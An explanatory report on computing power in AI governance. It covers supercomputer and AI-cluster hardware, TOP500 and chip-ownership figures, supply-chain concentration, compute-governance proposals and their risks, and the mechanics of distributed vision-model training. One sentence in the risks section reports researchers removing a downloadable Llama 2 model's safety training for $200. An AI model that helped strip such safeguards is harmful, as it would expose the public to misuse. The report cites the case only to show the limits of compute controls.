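# Supercomputing and Computing Power in the Governance of Civilian, Scientific and Military AI

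## What supercomputers, AI clusters and compute are

Compute is the computing power that trains or runs artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or the hardware that supplies it. Most of it comes from two kinds of large machine, supercomputers and AI clusters. Supercomputers mainly serve science and defence, and are usually run by governments or universities. AI clusters are large groups of AI chips, networked to train or run models, and are usually in commercial data centres. Governments fund both kinds of machine, decide who may use some of them, and restrict exports of their parts. They do this because similar hardware can forecast the weather, simulate a nuclear explosion or train a model that writes software. Their rules often depend on a number, such as a chip's speed or the total arithmetic in a training run, which is hard to interpret without some knowledge of how the machines work.

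### How a supercomputer is built

High-performance computing (HPC) is the use of many processors joined by fast networks to solve problems too large for one computer. A supercomputer is a very large HPC system. It is made up of nodes, each a computer with its own processors and memory. Many of the fastest machines pair central processing units (CPUs), which handle varied instructions, with graphics processing units (GPUs), which apply the same simple operation to thousands of numbers at once. A network called the interconnect carries data between nodes. A shared storage system keeps the input data, the results and periodic saves, so that a job lasting weeks can resume after a fault.

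A weather forecast shows how the parts depend on each other. Programmers divide the atmosphere into small boxes and give each node a block of them. Each node calculates how wind, temperature and pressure in its block will change over a short interval. Because air moves across the edges of the blocks, the nodes must exchange their edge values before they can start on the next interval. Processors do no useful work while they wait for data, so a slow interconnect or slow memory can waste very fast chips.

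### FLOP, FLOP/s and precision

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers stored in a computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP measures the total amount of computation, and FLOP/s measures how fast a computer performs it. A petaflop machine performs 10^15 operations per second, and an exaflop machine performs 10^18.

When a rule depends on the amount of computation, it matters how operations are counted. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a public dataset on AI training, counts a combined multiply-and-add as two FLOP and does not adjust for precision, the number of bits used for each number. Two training runs with the same FLOP total may therefore have made quite different demands on their hardware.

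A 64-bit number holds about 16 decimal digits, and a 16-bit number holds about three. Simulations often need 64-bit numbers because small rounding errors can build up over thousands of time steps. Neural networks tolerate rounding errors much better, and AI mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. Shorter numbers need less memory, network traffic and circuitry, so a chip can process many more of them per second.

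The peak speed of Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts use as a yardstick for AI hardware, is roughly 30 times higher at 8 bits than at 64 bits. Nvidia lists peaks of 67 trillion FLOP/s at 64 bits, about 990 trillion at 16 bits and about 1,980 trillion at 8 bits (the last two without a feature that skips zeros). The ratio of 8-bit to 64-bit speed varies between chip designs, so a machine's 64-bit speed is a poor guide to its AI performance.

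Whole supercomputers also run much faster at lower precision. The TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers, ranks them by High Performance Linpack (HPL), a test in which the machine solves a very large set of equations in 64-bit arithmetic. A second test, HPL-MxP, allows most of the arithmetic at lower precision and then refines the answer. According to Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026), a Russian trade-press account of the November list, the American machine El Capitan reached 1.809 exaflops on HPL and 16.7 on HPL-MxP, about nine times as much. The ranking also changes, with Frontier ahead of Aurora on HPL but behind it on HPL-MxP.

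The choice of speed figure changes practical conclusions. The largest training run with an estimate from Our World in Data is that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. El Capitan would need more than 16 years to perform that many operations at its HPL speed, but less than two years at its HPL-MxP speed. Both durations are only illustrations, because neither test is a training run.

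A third test, High-Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG), is closer to the weather example because processors spend much of their time waiting for data. El Capitan reached 17.41 petaflops on it, under 1% of its HPL result. Japan's Fugaku, which is outside the top five on HPL, ranked third on HPCG.

### How an AI cluster resembles a supercomputer, and how it differs

An AI cluster has the same four parts: processors, memory, interconnect and storage. Its processors are GPUs or similar chips that devote most of their circuitry to multiplying large grids of numbers, the main operation in a neural network. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit next to the processor inside the chip's package and feed it data, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware, produces most public estimates of the world's AI compute.

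| | Supercomputer | AI cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Main work | Simulation and other scientific computing, increasingly with AI | Training and running AI models |
| Precision that matters most | Often 64 bits | Mostly 16 bits or fewer |
| Usual operator | National laboratory, university or public centre | Technology or cloud company |
| Who gets time on it | Researchers who apply, and government programmes | The company's own staff and paying customers |
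| Usual public measure | HPL result in FLOP/s | Number of chips, electrical power or H100-equivalents |

The terminology is unsettled. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses "AI supercomputer" for both kinds of machine. In its dataset of 500 such systems from 2019 to 2025, performance doubled every nine months, while hardware cost and power needs each doubled every year. The largest system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, had 200,000 AI chips, cost $7 billion in hardware and drew 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households.

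On paper, an AI cluster of that size can outperform a supercomputer even in the 64-bit arithmetic used to rank supercomputers. 200,000 H100s have a combined 64-bit peak of about 13 exaflops, some seven times El Capitan's HPL result. Working machines generally fall short of their peak, and a simulation would also need suitable software and a network that fits its pattern of traffic. The two kinds of machine differ as much in who runs them and for what purpose as in their hardware. Public machines are also moving towards AI chips. Roach (2026), in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*, reported that Lux, a new system that the chip designer AMD developed with the US Department of Energy, entered the list at number 14 with AMD's Instinct MI355X GPUs, which AMD also sells for AI work.

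### Training and inference

Training fits a model to data. The model makes predictions for a batch of examples, then software measures the errors and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce those errors. When thousands of chips share the work, they must combine their results at every step, much as the nodes in a weather simulation exchange data at the edges of their regions. A large training run therefore depends heavily on the interconnect that links the chips.

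Inference is running the trained model. One request usually needs far fewer chips than training did, and separate requests can be processed independently, so a company can spread inference over many buildings. A small enough model can run on an edge device, such as the computer in a drone or camera.

Inference also puts a different strain on the hardware. A language model produces text piece by piece, and the chips must fetch the model's weights from memory again for each piece, so memory speed and the links between chips often limit output more than arithmetic does. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year. Capacity for 8-bit computing grew only 2.6-fold in the same year, so counting FLOP/s alone would have missed a good part of the growth.

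Few companies publish how they divide their compute between training and inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts roughly half of OpenAI's 2025 compute in research and training and half in inference, with a higher research share in 2024. In 2024, at least, most of the research and training compute went to experiments, and less went to the final training runs, whose FLOP totals appear in public datasets.

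### Capacity and use

Analysts describe a machine's capacity in FLOP/s and its actual use as a total number of FLOP. To convert one to the other, they need to know how many chips worked on a job, for how long, and how close to peak speed the chips ran.

A training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would take about 55 days on 200,000 H100s at 16 bits if every chip ran at its peak throughout, and about 137 days at 40% of peak. Supercomputers also fall short of their peaks, even on HPL, a test that suits them. China's LineShine, first on the TOP500, reached 2.198 exaflops on HPL, while its theoretical maximum is 2.736 exaflops according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026).

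Nearly all estimates of the world's AI compute are estimates of capacity, usually expressed in H100-equivalents. As Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains, analysts divide a chip's peak 8-bit rate by that of an H100 and multiply by the number of chips, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit makes different chips comparable, but it leaves out memory and networking and does not show whether the chips are running.

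Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Perhaps 12 to 16 million of these were running, because chips take time to install.

### Where the machines are

The November 2026 TOP500 list had only 27 new systems (5.4%), the lowest turnover in its history, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). The United States had 163 systems on the list and China had 18. In *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, Shilov (2026) linked the low turnover to AI data centres taking the new hardware while traditional supercomputers became a lower priority.

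Turnover alone would be weak evidence for that, since it also falls when operators keep old machines longer or do not submit new ones, but chip sales support the explanation. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Little of this new capacity appeared on the TOP500. Many companies never submit their AI clusters, so the list covers a shrinking share of the world's large machines.

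Ownership of AI compute is concentrated. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and that Google alone held about a quarter.

Owners and users are often different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud providers, while Google and Meta devote much of theirs to advertising, recommendations and, in Google's case, outside customers. Epoch AI gives these median estimates of what the five leading American developers were using in December 2025:

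| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to about 6 million, probably less than half of what was running worldwide. The rest went to smaller developers, models that anyone can download, and AI for images, biology, robotics and recommendations.

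According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. China's share is larger when measured by number of chips, at about 18%, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data. The two shares differ because Chinese buyers rely more on slower chips.

Epoch AI's ownership data, which leave out smuggled chips, give China a lower share, just over 5% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the smuggled amount at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of all compute in China. Adding the median to the ownership figure brings China's share to about 8%, which accounts for much of the difference.

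Germany, Japan and France were earlier leaders in high-performance computing, but Epoch AI found in May 2025 that they played only marginal roles in AI clusters, even though Germany has the fifth-fastest machine on the TOP500.

### Dual use, and compute as a lever

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. HPC is a clear example. In *High-performance computing leadership to enable advances in artificial intelligence*, Tourassi, Shankar and Wang list pandemic research, climate modelling and national security among its applications. The software and data determine what a system is used for, so an inspector who saw only the chips would have trouble telling a climate model from a weapons simulation. AI clusters pose the same problem because one cluster can train a model for a hospital one month and for an air force the next.

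Using compute as a lever means influencing what people do with AI through the hardware they need for it. A government can supply compute, for example by building public machines or paying for researchers' time on commercial ones. It can ration compute by deciding which projects get access first. It can deny chips to foreign buyers by refusing export licences. It can also monitor compute by requiring reports on large training runs or tracking where chips go.

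These aims compete when chips are short. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, argued in May 2026 that chip production had become the limit on how fast anyone could add compute. In its view, scarcity gives the United States more leverage and more reason to put every chip to its most valuable use. It recommended that Congress spend significantly more on the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to compute, because rising chip costs could price them out.

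Monitoring AI computing sites requires knowing where they are, and public knowledge of their locations is incomplete. In September 2026, the map in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 large sites, which held an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.

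## Why policy briefs single out computing power

A policy brief is a short document that recommends action to a government. Briefs on compute make four main arguments: science needs high-performance computing, economic competitiveness depends on it, national security depends on it, and compute is easier to govern than the data and algorithms that also go into AI. Writers who start from any of the first three usually ask for more machines, while those who start from the fourth usually ask for monitoring or limits.

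### Arguments for more compute

Ewa Deelman, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, and her co-authors made the scientific case in the journal *Science*. Lee's *Scientists Call for National Strategy on High-Performance Computing* summarises their argument that the United States had built its first exascale machines but had no clear plan for what should follow, while the European Union, China and Japan had coordinated programmes. The researchers wanted a federal task force to write a ten-year national roadmap. Some of them worked at Oak Ridge and Lawrence Livermore national laboratories, which run exascale machines, so they had both expertise and an interest in the outcome.

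Scientists keep asking for larger machines because a model has to fit on the computer that runs it. *A New Frontier*, a 2022 report from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, gives the example of fluid crossing the pores of a membrane. The flow takes place at 100 nanometres or less, but its visible effects are about 10,000 times larger, and a simulation that links the two has to cover both scales.

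ITIF also makes the economic case, citing a study of 175 industrial firms by Hyperion Research, a market-research company that specialises in HPC. On average, the firms earned $452 in revenue for every dollar they invested in HPC, but only about $38 in profit or cost savings. Transport firms had the highest revenue per dollar ($1,804) but the lowest profit or savings ($16). Neither measure shows what a country would gain from another public supercomputer, because these firms had chosen projects that suited HPC, and their revenue also depended on staff, factories and customers.

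In the CNAS report *Global Compute and National Security*, Egan (2025) argued that the country that leads in supplying compute to the world will have the most influence over the rules for its use. She wanted the United States to keep the most advanced training at home and among its closest allies, deny China compute that could give it a military advantage, and offer less advanced capacity to partners.

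Egan wrote six months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 and used much less compute than comparable Western models. Some commentators concluded that compute mattered less than the US government had assumed. Egan answered that reaching any given level of capability takes less compute over time, but each advance at the frontier still takes more. She also quoted DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

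Rand (2023) warned in *Reducing Strategic Risks of Advanced Computing Technologies* that pursuing leadership can itself make a country less secure. A state cannot verify what AI or computing a rival has built into its military systems, so it has to judge by appearances. If a government announces that it intends to lead without explaining what the lead is for, rivals may read this as the start of an arms race and build up their own capacity.

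Briefs that call for more high-performance computing (HPC) and briefs that call for limits on it both assume that compute is decisive. Egan's brief calls for more compute for partners and less for China. If efficient methods allowed powerful AI to be built with little compute, extra machines would bring a smaller lead and restrictions would prevent less. The scientific case for more HPC would weaken less, because a more detailed weather model needs more arithmetic however AI develops.

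### Four properties that make compute governable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for governing AI through compute. Its 19 authors came from universities, research institutes and OpenAI.

Policy briefs start with evidence that compute matters. The compute used to train notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years, doubling about every six months. Developers kept spending because the results kept improving. Researchers have described this pattern in scaling laws, which relate a model's error on its training task to its size and the amount of compute and data used to train it. The laws are less reliable for predicting particular skills, which can appear suddenly.

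They then describe four properties that, in their view, make compute easier to govern than the other inputs to AI:

- **Detectability.** Large-scale training takes thousands of chips in one place. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, even before cooling and storage. The buildings can cover several football fields, and their owners need permits and a large power supply.
- **Excludability.** Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Two users also cannot occupy the same capacity at once. Data and algorithms are different, because anyone with a copy can make more copies. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.
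- **Quantifiability.** Regulators can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections. They would find it much harder to compare the talent of two research teams.
- **Supply chain concentration.** Only a few companies can carry out some of the steps needed to make advanced chips, and newcomers would need many years and billions of dollars to join them.

Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four. They do not rate data, algorithms or talent high on any.

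### Who supplies the chain

Several companies contribute to an AI chip before anyone trains a model on it. A company such as Nvidia designs the chip, and a contract manufacturer makes it with lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon using light. Memory makers supply its high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Cloud companies buy many of the finished chips and rent out time on them.

| Step | Largest suppliers | What the figure covers |
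|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML, the only maker | Extreme ultraviolet machines, early 2024 |
| Fabrication | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% | All contract chipmaking, second quarter of 2026 |
| Memory | SK hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | HBM revenue, second quarter of 2026 |
| Chip design | Nvidia, over 90% | Data-centre GPUs, early 2024 or before |
| Cloud | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | Spending on cloud infrastructure, third quarter of 2026 |

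The lithography and design figures come from Sastry and colleagues. The fabrication shares are estimates by the research firm TrendForce, reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) and Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). Because these estimates include ordinary chips, they probably understate TSMC's share of the most advanced ones. Sastry and colleagues put the company's share of contract manufacturing at 10 nanometres and below at about 90% in 2020.

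The leading company in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) can change within months. *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, gives the shares in the table and shows SK hynix falling from 58% a quarter earlier. A later report, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026), describes an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein, based on export statistics, that Samsung overtook SK hynix in the third quarter. The order matters less for export policy than the fact that two South Korean companies and one American company take practically all the revenue.

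Air Street Press' more recent *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) also points to Nvidia's lead in chip design, projecting that the company will account for about 91% of this year's citations of the AI chips the index tracks. The index comes from an investor, and because it counts citations, it may understate chips that large companies use mainly in their own products. Epoch AI also notes that Nvidia's top four or five customers brought in about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026.

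The cloud market is the least concentrated step. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports Synergy Research Group figures showing that the three largest providers together held 61% of the market. Amazon's share had fallen three percentage points in a year, and SpaceX and Anthropic had entered the top ten for the first time.

A government benefits from this concentration only if it has authority over the companies or can persuade a government that does. ASML is Dutch and TSMC is Taiwanese, so the United States needs its allies' cooperation at two of the narrowest points in the supply chain. Restrictions also give their targets a reason to build a separate supply chain. Egan put China's investment through its state chip fund at close to $100 billion, and Evertiq reported that revenue at SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, rose 20% in a single quarter. *A Framework for the Private Governance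 of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) predicts that any further controls, such as enforcement features inside chips, would strengthen this incentive.

### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues argue that the four properties give governments three abilities. Visibility is knowing who is developing and using advanced AI. Allocation is influencing who gets computing power and for what purpose. Enforcement is responding when someone breaks a rule.

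Suppose a law required safety tests before anyone trained a very large model. Large clusters are detectable, so regulators could use chip purchases and power demand to find the developers able to train such a model. Because compute is quantifiable, they could also compare each cluster's capacity with the size of training run that the law covered. Compute is also excludable, which means regulators could order a cloud provider to cut off a developer that skipped the tests. They would not need to send many orders, since there are only a few large providers.

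Allocation can mean subsidising compute for chosen fields, such as clean energy or public health. Sastry and colleagues also discuss a joint international AI project and a public reserve of compute that could speed up or slow down AI development.

Sastry and colleagues' more ambitious ideas for enforcement build the rules into the hardware. A chip might refuse to connect to more than a set number of others, or stop working when its licence expires. A large training run might need digital keys held by several parties, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one authorised person to unlock them. The researchers call such measures highly speculative. Two years later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the main policy instruments still assumed such controls were feasible without demonstrating it.

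This approach focuses on how developers make models, although most regulation of other products targets their use. Sastry and colleagues give two reasons for acting earlier. A copy of a finished model can run on a small amount of hardware, so regulators would struggle to find every copy, especially after a theft or a public release. A single use can also cause harm far beyond where it happens, for example if a model helps someone design a pathogen. Governments already regulate inputs for similar reasons. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention covers the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons.

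### How the properties hold up on three kinds of machine

The case for compute governance is mainly about large commercial clusters. The properties that make computing power governable are weaker for a national science machine and weaker still for a classified military system.

| | Commercial training cluster | National science machine | Classified military system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Usually, from its size and power demand | Usually, because the operator publicises it | The building perhaps, its contents rarely |
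| Excludable | Yes, by the cloud provider or chip supplier | Yes, by the public body that allots time | New chips yes, installed chips hardly |
| Quantifiable | Hardware yes, individual jobs only from company records | Speed yes, but often at 64 bits only | By its owner, not by outsiders |
| Concentrated supply | Yes | Largely the same suppliers | Yes, unless the state has its own |

OpenAI is a commercial example. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main computing providers in 2026. Any of them could stop serving OpenAI, although it could move some of its work to the other two. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's capacity from power figures that OpenAI disclosed, which were 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 0.6 gigawatts a year later.

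Even measuring commercial compute depends partly on what companies disclose. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the global total for AI chips is based on financial reports and analysts' estimates. A regulator with legal powers could demand better data from companies in its own country, but would have to estimate the rest.

Scientific supercomputers are easy to find when their owners publicize them. The United States announced Frontier, at Oak Ridge, in May 2022 with a speed of 1.102 exaflops. ITIF notes that China may have had two exascale machines a year earlier but did not formally submit either to the TOP500 list. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving non-AI compute out of any controls to protect ordinary research. This exclusion is hard to apply to scientific supercomputers, because the same machine may do both AI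 and non-AI work, and only its operator has the records to separate them.

Satellite images of a military site might reveal a large building and its power supply, but they would not show which chips were inside or what the chips were doing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that large numbers of chips are detectable and easy to quantify, but warns that some may sit in sensitive military facilities or alongside other computers. A government can count its own military machines, though the regulator and the user are then parts of the same state. Foreign governments have the most influence before the chips are delivered, when they can refuse to sell them.

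Excludability can even work against the state that operates the system. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) points out that a government may believe it has a sovereign system while a vendor holds the keys, the software that assigns work to the machines is proprietary, or part of the system runs in another country. The vendor may then be better placed than the government to switch the system off. Most compute governance deals with developing models, but the paper gives equal weight to running them, because an armed force could lose access during an operation.

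### Risks and objections

Sastry and colleagues write that compute governance has risks as well as benefits, and they devote a chapter to the risks. Several of them worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the paper by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, calls suspicion of bias towards AI developers "healthy". This suspicion matters most for proposals to license large training runs, because licences could protect established developers from new competitors.

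**Privacy.** If cloud companies have to report what their customers compute, the reports may reveal trade secrets or personal information. A government database of these reports would also attract spies. Sastry and colleagues would limit the rules to industrial-scale AI compute, which few individuals buy directly. They estimated that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022. That share has almost certainly risen with the rapid growth in AI capacity, so the same rules would now reach more customers.

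Controls on compute could concentrate power. A government that can switch off chips or veto training runs could use that power to suppress dissent or favour particular companies, and hackers might take over the off switch. Compute would still be concentrated without these controls, since five companies already own most of the world's AI compute. Policies that spread it more widely may also make it harder to monitor, because regulators can watch a handful of large owners more easily than hundreds of small ones.

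Restricting computing power can hold back innovation. The digital economy makes up about a tenth of US output by one official estimate, and much of it grew because people could compute without asking permission. Customer checks that affect only the largest buyers today could cover much of the industry as ordinary projects use more computing power. Banning chip exports to an entire country also stops its harmless research. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues that governments have so far used compute mainly to limit or deny capabilities to adversaries, which is a poor model for regulating a domestic industry they want to succeed.

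Buyers have got around chip controls by smuggling restricted chips, renting them through the cloud or using larger numbers of permitted ones. Egan cites smuggling as one reason restriction alone will not preserve the American lead. She also reports that close allies have begun to call for non-American compute. She proposes combining stricter enforcement with attractive offers to partners, so that fewer countries want an alternative.

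Some dangerous uses of AI need too little compute for any of these measures to catch. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 used. Researchers used one GPU and $200 to remove the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2, which anyone could download. Sastry and colleagues accept that small systems, such as specialised military AI, need other forms of regulation.

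## How computer vision at scale depends on many machines working as one

Computer vision is the part of AI that extracts information from images, such as the number of ships in a harbour or the height of a forest. Developers train the largest vision models on hundreds of chips at once, and analysing all the video from one wide-area military camera can take more than a hundred chips. But many finished models are small enough to run on a single chip. Governments can therefore use compute to influence training and large-scale video analysis much more than the use of these smaller models.

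### One training step

Large vision models usually rely on data parallelism, in which every chip holds a copy of the model and works on different images. One training step then runs as follows:

1. Software draws a batch of images at random and gives each chip an equal share.
2. Each chip runs its images through the model and measures the error in the output.
3. Working back from the last layer to the first, each chip computes a gradient. For every weight in the model, the gradient gives the change in error that a slight increase in that weight would cause.
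4. The chips average their gradients in an operation called all-reduce, which leaves the same average on every chip.
5. Each chip multiplies the average by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from its weights.

The update is w ← w − ηg, where w stands for the weights, η for the learning rate and g for the average gradient. All the copies start with the same weights and make the same change, so they stay identical. Every chip has to finish before the next step can begin, so one slow chip or cable delays all the others.

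### The cost of combining gradients

All-reduce puts the heaviest load on the network. A model with 7 billion parameters (weights) has a gradient of 7 billion numbers, or 14 GB at 2 bytes each. If 255 chips sent their gradients to a 256th chip to be summed, that chip would receive about 3.6 TB at every step.

The ring method spreads this load evenly. Software arranges N chips in a ring and cuts each gradient into N pieces. In each of N − 1 rounds, every chip passes one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own values. Each chip then holds the complete sum for one piece, and another N − 1 rounds carry the finished pieces to all the chips. Since each piece is 1/N of the gradient, every chip sends this much data per step:

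2 × (N − 1)/N × gradient size

With 256 chips, that is about 28 GB each. The amount barely rises as the cluster grows, because the factor cannot exceed 2. Link speed makes a much bigger difference. The exchange takes 0.56 seconds over a 400-gigabit link (50 GB/s), common in AI clusters, and 224 seconds over a 1-gigabit link (0.125 GB/s), common in offices.

These times add up over a long run. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision model of 6.7 billion parameters that Meta trained in a million steps. Training took 61,440 GPU-hours on 256 H100s, or ten days at about 0.86 seconds per step. Over 1-gigabit links, the exchanges alone would have taken about seven years.

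Large machines mix faster and slower links. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) reports link speeds for JUPITER, Germany's exascale supercomputer. Two GPUs in the same node share 300 GB/s, counting both directions. Each node also has four adapters for traffic to other nodes, each carrying only 25 GB/s. At that speed, the 28 GB exchange would take 1.1 seconds.

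Software can reduce the traffic on slow links by adding up gradients inside each server first. Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, did this at Facebook and then combined the totals across 32 servers. They also found that exchanging data between pairs of servers was three times as fast as passing it around a ring, because the pairwise method needs 10 rounds to move the same amount of data that the ring moves in 62.

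Overlapping the exchange of gradients with their computation hides much of the remaining delay. The gradient for the last layer is ready first, so the chips can start exchanging it while they compute the gradient for the layer before. ResNet-50, the model that Goyal and colleagues trained, had only 25 million parameters and a gradient of 100 MB. The network had to carry about 200 MB during the 0.12-second backward computation, or roughly 15 gigabits per second with overheads, which their 50-gigabit Ethernet could handle. But overlap does not reduce the amount of data, and no backward pass in a run like DINOv3's would last long enough to hide a 224-second exchange.

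### When the model itself must be split

Training takes far more memory than storing the finished model. A common method needs about 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs about 112 GB, more than the 80 GB on an H100 GPU. The intermediate results for each image take up additional memory.

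Sharding solves this by storing only a slice of the model's data on each chip. With eight chips, each one stores 14 GB instead of 112 GB. Before computing a layer, each chip collects the weights it is missing from the others, and it discards them afterwards. The chips collect the weights once in the forward pass and again in the backward pass, and they still have to combine their gradients, so each chip sends about 42 GB per step instead of 28 GB.

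Developers can keep most of this traffic on fast links by sharding only within each server. Each chip then exchanges only its own slice of the gradient with other servers. In the example, with eight chips per server, each chip exchanges about 3.5 GB, which takes 0.07 seconds at 50 GB/s. *TESSERA v2* (Ball, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used this hybrid arrangement to train a satellite-imagery model with 2 billion parameters on 512 GPUs.

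Some models must be split further. Several chips can share the arithmetic of one layer, but this is practical only over very fast links because they must exchange results at every layer. Groups of chips can also hold successive layers and pass data along like an assembly line, or each chip can take one region of a large image or map. *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling* (2026) combines four kinds of splitting on JUPITER and Finland's LUMI. Its larger JUPITER configuration has about 2.4 billion parameters and uses a grid of 360 by 180 positions.

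Many useful models do not need to be split across GPUs. *Clay v1.5* (2026), an open model for satellite images, fit on one GPU along with 32 image tiles, so plain data parallelism was enough.

### Storage and image decoding

Chips also sit idle when images arrive too slowly. Goyal's team trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labelled photographs, and went through it 90 times in an hour, which required about 32,000 images per second. At a typical 110 kilobytes per image, storage had to deliver about 3.5 GB/s.

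The images are compressed, so processors must also decode, crop and resize them before training. If one CPU core can prepare 200 images a second, a run at that speed needs 160 cores just to supply the GPUs. Developers can limit delays by decoding on the GPU, storing prepared images or loading the next batch during the current step. Each of Facebook's servers had 3.2 TB of local storage, enough for all of ImageNet.

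This bottleneck is worst for small models on fast chips. DINOv3 is so large that its 256 GPUs processed only about 4,700 images per second, even though they were far faster than Facebook's.

Satellite archives can be difficult to deliver to the machines that train on them. *Clay v1.5* used 33.8 TB of training data, which would take 11 minutes to transfer over a 50 GB/s link and about three days over a 1-gigabit link. For TESSERA v2, each training example is a year of observations of one 10-metre square of ground. Software picks these squares at random from 3.4 million image patches, so it has to collect many small pieces of data from across the archive.

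### Why large images cost so much

Most recent vision models are vision transformers. They cut an image into square patches and use an operation called attention to compare every patch with every other. With patches 16 pixels wide, an image 224 pixels square has 14 × 14 = 196 patches, and one 1,024 pixels square has 64 × 64 = 4,096. The larger image has about 21 times as many patches, so comparing every pair takes about 437 times as much computation.

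The rest of the model processes each patch separately, so its computation rises only 21-fold. For a typical 24-layer model with 300 million parameters, total computation rises about 34-fold.

Shrinking the image would save compute but lose small objects. In the satellite pictures that Meta used for one version of DINOv3, each pixel covers 0.6 metres, so a car is about eight pixels long. At a quarter of the resolution, it would be two pixels long. Developers often cut large images into tiles, which keeps the detail but hides whatever lies beyond the edge of each tile. They can also train mainly on small images. DINOv3's first million training steps used crops of 256 pixels or less, and a later stage of 10,000 steps used crops of up to 768 pixels.

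Some scientific work needs the large images throughout. *Samples, Sources, Space* (2026) describes models of the human brain's microscopic structure that process 4,101 patches and other items per image, about as many as a 1,024-pixel square produces. The researchers used 64 to 256 of JUPITER's chips at a time, depending on the model's size.

### How much compute vision models take to train

In 2017, training on many chips was as much a mathematical problem as an electronic one. ResNet-50 took 29 hours to train on eight GPUs. Goyal and colleagues cut this to one hour with 256 GPUs, but to use them all fully they had to raise the batch size from 256 images to 8,192. A larger batch means fewer updates to the model per pass through the data. They compensated by raising the learning rate in proportion, increasing it gradually over the first five passes to keep training stable.

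The final error was 23.74%, compared with 23.60% for the eight-GPU run. Without the gradual start it was 24.84%, and with the old learning rate it was 41.67%. Accuracy also fell when the batch grew much beyond 8,000 images, which limited the number of chips that could usefully share the work. Five months later, Akiba and Suzuki (2017) reported in *Extremely Large Minibatch SGD* training the same model in 15 minutes on 1,024 GPUs, with accuracy about one percentage point lower.

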